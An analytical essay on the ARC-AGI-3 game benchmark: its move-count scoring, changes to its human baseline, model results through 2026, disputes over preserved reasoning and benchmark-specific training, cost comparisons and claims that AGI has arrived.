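Comparing how fast two systems learn requires a unit. LeCun and his co-authors did not specify one, and Chollet's 2019 formula used bits of information that nobody can count. ARC Prize chose moves for its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026 as a set of 135 small computer games without instructions. A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", so its choice of people for the comparison matters a great deal.

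### Counting moves

According to the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, each game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and the picture changes only when the player acts. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules that earlier ones introduced. ARC Prize published 25 deliberately easier games. It keeps the other 110 private, half for testing companies' models and half for its annual contest.

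A move is a command that reaches the game. Reasoning beforehand costs nothing, however long it takes. The score for each completed level is

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

If a person and an AI each need 10 moves, the AI scores 100%. An AI that needs 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that needs 100 scores (10/100)² = 1%. Without the square, these two would score 50% and 10%. ARC Prize wanted to give little credit for blind trial and error, which can eventually solve a level without understanding it. The top entries in a trial contest in 2025 had worked largely by searching through possible moves, and the best scored 12.58%. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so an official test would stop the AI that needs 100 moves after 50.

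Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An AI that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%.

The score penalizes wrong guesses because each one uses up moves. But people also guess wrongly, and the human count includes their wasted moves. A model that wastes no more moves on wrong guesses than the person it is compared with therefore loses no points for them, which is a sensible way to treat mistakes that a learner cannot avoid. ARC Prize also estimated how few moves a player who already knew the rules would need. The difference between that number and the best human first attempt is how many moves it took to learn the game.

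### Which human?

In March, ARC Prize based its human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 on the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. It left out the best player because a single run might be a fluke. In April it switched to the median player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that even the second-best run could owe too much to luck. On at least one level, an early choice that the player had no way to judge could rule out the shortest route.

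Suppose ten people try a level and six finish it, in 10, 12, 15, 18, 24 and 40 moves. Under the March rule, the human baseline is the second-best result, 12 moves, so an AI that takes 18 moves scores (12/18)² = 44%. Under the April rule, ARC Prize uses the median result among the people who finished, or the slower of the middle two if the number of finishers is even. The baseline is then 18 moves, and the same AI scores 100%. The change lowered the standard for "human-level" from playing almost as well as the best of ten people to playing as well as a middling person who finished.

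ARC Prize reported that its April changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. But no leading model scored 1% at the time, and a slower human baseline raises a model's score most when the model is already close to human pace.

The other change in April raised the maximum score on a level from 100% to 115%, so that good levels can make up for a bad one. (The formula in the technical paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.) In a game with five levels, a player who gets 115% on the first four and 70% on the last now scores (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.7)/15 = 100%, up from 90% under the old cap. A score of 70% means about 20% more moves than the human number. So a perfect total no longer requires matching people on every level, although ARC Prize's announcement still describes it that way.

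The human data came from 458 members of the public, who played at a test centre in San Francisco. They earned about $130 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. They did not know the test had anything to do with AI. Each player had one attempt at each game, so the results reflect learning rather than practice. The technical paper, which covers 414 candidate games, reports 486 people and 2,893 attempts.

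ARC Prize describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans because at least one person solved each game. This is true, but it follows from how ARC Prize chose the games. About ten people tried each candidate, and the designers revised or dropped any that fewer than two of them solved. With ten players, a game that each had only a 20% chance of solving would pass this test 62% of the time.

People solved the 25 public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35, and most players failed in 15 of the 25 games. The public games are the easier ones. Alberto wrote in July that humans reliably score above 90%, which is too high. In the game sp80, 2 of 12 players finished all six levels. Players cannot score more than the combined weight of the levels they finish, so those 12 people could not have averaged more than about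 35%, however few moves they used.

ARC Prize's yardstick for each level is therefore a middling performer among the people who finished it, not the average person tested. Fewer people finish the harder levels. On the last level of sp80, which carries 29% of the game's score, the yardstick is the slower of the two people who finished. It can also be a different person on every level. Nobody played all the games, and anyone who did would very probably score well below 100%.

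ARC Prize's choice to leave out the people who failed is reasonable for this purpose, because they have no number of moves to compare. But a model that matches ARC Prize's human number has done better than most of the people who took the test. In 15 of the public games, the median player never finished the last level.

### From below 1% to 100%

The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score of any model at launch, 0.37%. The table gives later scores in two set-ups. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies from move to move. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning.

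| Reported | Model | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

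The models' failures also changed. In the spring, the most common problem ARC Prize found in its recordings was that a model identified what a key did but did not turn this into a rule it could use. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle confidently on a false theory, while GPT-5.5 often named the right idea among several others but never committed to it. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always worked out how a game operated and lost later, on levels that required a long plan.

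GPT-6 Astra kept notes in its own compressed, algebra-like notation, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which steps remained. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

Once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays at about human pace. This is contrary to what ARC Prize expected, which was that the number of moves would still separate people from machines after machines could finish the games, because a machine might need far more exploration. If the pattern holds, counting moves adds less than ARC Prize hoped, since a list of the levels each model finished would rank the leading models in much the same way.

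### Did the companies train for it?

Counting moves measures only the experience a player gains inside a game, so a company could raise a model's score by training it beforehand on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by making the private games unlike the public ones and each game unlike the rest. As one check, its designers considered two games too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was less than half the length of two separate solutions.

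These precautions protect the individual games but not the format, which had been public since March. Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the record in July, and ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger reasoning. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic had developed the model after the format became public, and compared the result with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness, and it tied statistically with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

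Ning thought this pattern would fit training on puzzle games of this kind, though the test could not show what Anthropic had used. A general improvement in learning should also have helped with the unfamiliar combination. The test covered only one small benchmark and one model, and nobody has published a similar comparison for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's 99.9% is strong evidence that it can work out unfamiliar games of this type, but weaker evidence that it can learn other kinds of things equally fast.

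### Is memory a form of help?

The same model scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games. The dispute over this gap began with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI complained that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each move, and reported a score of 38.3% instead of 7.8% when the model kept its reasoning and summarized old material to save space. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as accepting general settings that any customer can use but ruling out software that is made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format.

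Excluding special software makes sense because a score achieved with it partly measures the people who wrote it. ARC Prize had hired researchers to write software around a model for three of its games, and then tried that software on the others. With software from a team at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

Preserved reasoning is different because all it contains about the games is what the model worked out while playing. The people in the test centre remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. They had no scratch pad, whereas a model in the standard set-up can write notes, so neither arrangement exactly matches the human one. But a model that has to rebuild its understanding of the game from notes before every move is much less like the human players than one that remembers.

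Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort support this reading. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. With notes only, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and did worse with a little reasoning than with none (35.2%). This may be because a model that reasons privately loses those thoughts, while a model told not to reason puts more into its reply, which it keeps. On the runs that succeeded both ways, preserving the reasoning also made Astra about 3.7 times faster and halved the text it processed. The standard set-up seems to test note-taking at least as much as learning.

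ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should manage with notes alone, and the standard set-up lets it compare companies' models on equal terms. It now publishes both scores. The higher score is the fairer one for judging whether a machine learns as efficiently as a person. People may not have perfect recall of every earlier move, but forgetting is a human limitation that ARC Prize never set out to test for in machines.

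### Moves, money and energy

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its participants roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. This ratio overstates the gap, because people failed most of the games they were paid to attempt. At the 42% success rate of the public games, and with the $5 bonus, each human solution cost about $35, which makes Astra about ten times as expensive. The private games are harder, so the true ratio is probably smaller. Similar spending used to buy less. In July, Alberto reported that testing GPT-5.6 Sol had cost almost $20,000, for a score of 7.8%.

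ARC Prize also tried to compare energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 0.6 cents a session, or 0.067 cents for each of about nine games. Astra's $342 a game is roughly 500,000 times as much, but this compares a company's full price, including chips and profit, with only the electricity for a brain. By the same method, the participants' pay was about 19,000 times the cost of running their brains. A fair comparison would need the electricity that Astra used. People would very probably use less, though nobody knows by how much.

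Astra needs about half as many moves as a person but costs about ten times as much. Which of these matters depends on why one wants to measure learning. The technical paper lists data, time, computing power and risk as resources a learner might save, and treats the number of moves as a measure of all four. Moves do reflect data and risk, since each one is a new observation and a chance to lose. But they don't reflect computing power, because a model that considered thousands of possibilities before moving would get the same score as one that made the same moves immediately.

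Chollet's 2019 definition also ignored computation, whereas under Wang's the result should include how much was used. Counting moves makes most sense where trials are expensive and computation is cheap, as in a laboratory.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might come to see the model as the arrival of AGI and that he personally thought OpenAI had reached it. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived."

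Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's claim sounded more like marketing than measurement, but it also criticizes Marcus. He had helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, yet he now pointed to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. That criticism has some force, because grading Astra against the ten abilities already listed in the definition would have answered Huang better than a harder standard.

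Marcus called Astra itself a genuine advance in a post that a forum user, gleem, quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*. He has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra wrote out and manipulated such models of the games. Astra's notes support the view that these models are useful, but they give less support to the idea that engineers must build them in by hand, because Astra made up its own notation as it played.

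ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it held to this in September, when it called Astra a step change but noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. In April it had published its human data with the comment "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." ARC Prize thus treats failure on the games as proof that AGI is absent, but does not treat success as proof that it has arrived. These positions are consistent if the games are a minimum requirement. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires human efficiency at any skill a human can acquire, and Astra has shown it at one family of skills.

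Chollet changed his forecast. When the benchmark launched, he guessed that a leading model would master it in about a year, depending on how directly developers aimed at it. It took six months, and he concluded that progress was about twice as fast as he had expected.

The AGI Society, a research association, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It noted that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Astra had not been tested on many of the proposals, and the society relied on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test. The latter asks whether a machine can create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, announced within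 days of the AGI claims, came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it.

That warning is important for any standard based on breadth, because a company's models might together satisfy a definition that none of them meets alone. One model may prove theorems, another may be cheap enough to run all day, and a third may rarely invent facts.

### Invention and research judgement

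On 4 December ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest. The best entry on the games, by Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with software that runs offline, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. Such tasks will be hard to reconcile with the series' principle that ordinary people should find the tasks easy. Most people rarely invent anything new to the world, so the designers will have to find small inventions that an untrained person can make in a few minutes, or compare machines with a more select group.

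*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares 20 models with experts on eight AI research problems that have no known best answer. A model has to design experiments, draw conclusions from the results and use them to plan the next experiments. The benchmark measures efficiency by the computing power these experiments use, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts moves. If an expert reaches a certain result with 100 hours of computing and a model reaches it with 50, the model is twice as efficient.

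Models were compared with the best expert attempt at each task. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each task, so each comparison was with the best of roughly three people. This is stricter than comparing with the median but much less strict than comparing with the best of all 24.

They also estimate that the efficiency of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Doubling every 5.0 months would mean a fivefold improvement in a year, and doubling every 1.7 months would mean more than a hundredfold. Either would be remarkable, but a forecast that gave only the sixteenfold improvement implied by the central estimate would hide how wide the range is.

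*TasteVal* leaves out the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste. Anthropic has tried to measure something close to it by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs at first, hardly more than chance. After discussion, and after Anthropic kept only the pairs with strong and clear preferences, estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers 60% of the time, a score that random guessing would reach about one time in 25. Human judgment is a much less precise benchmark when people disagree with one another, and some of the 17-point gap could reflect which researchers Anthropic happened to ask.

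Judging proposals may also be harder for models because they get so little feedback. The technical paper on ARC-AGI-3 had argued in the spring that current models do best where something can check their answers exactly. In a game, a player with a false theory soon finds out, because it fails to open the next level. In *TasteVal*, the outcome of one experiment can correct the design of the next. A research proposal has no outcome until somebody carries it out, so a model that prefers the weaker of two proposals gets no sign that it chose badly.
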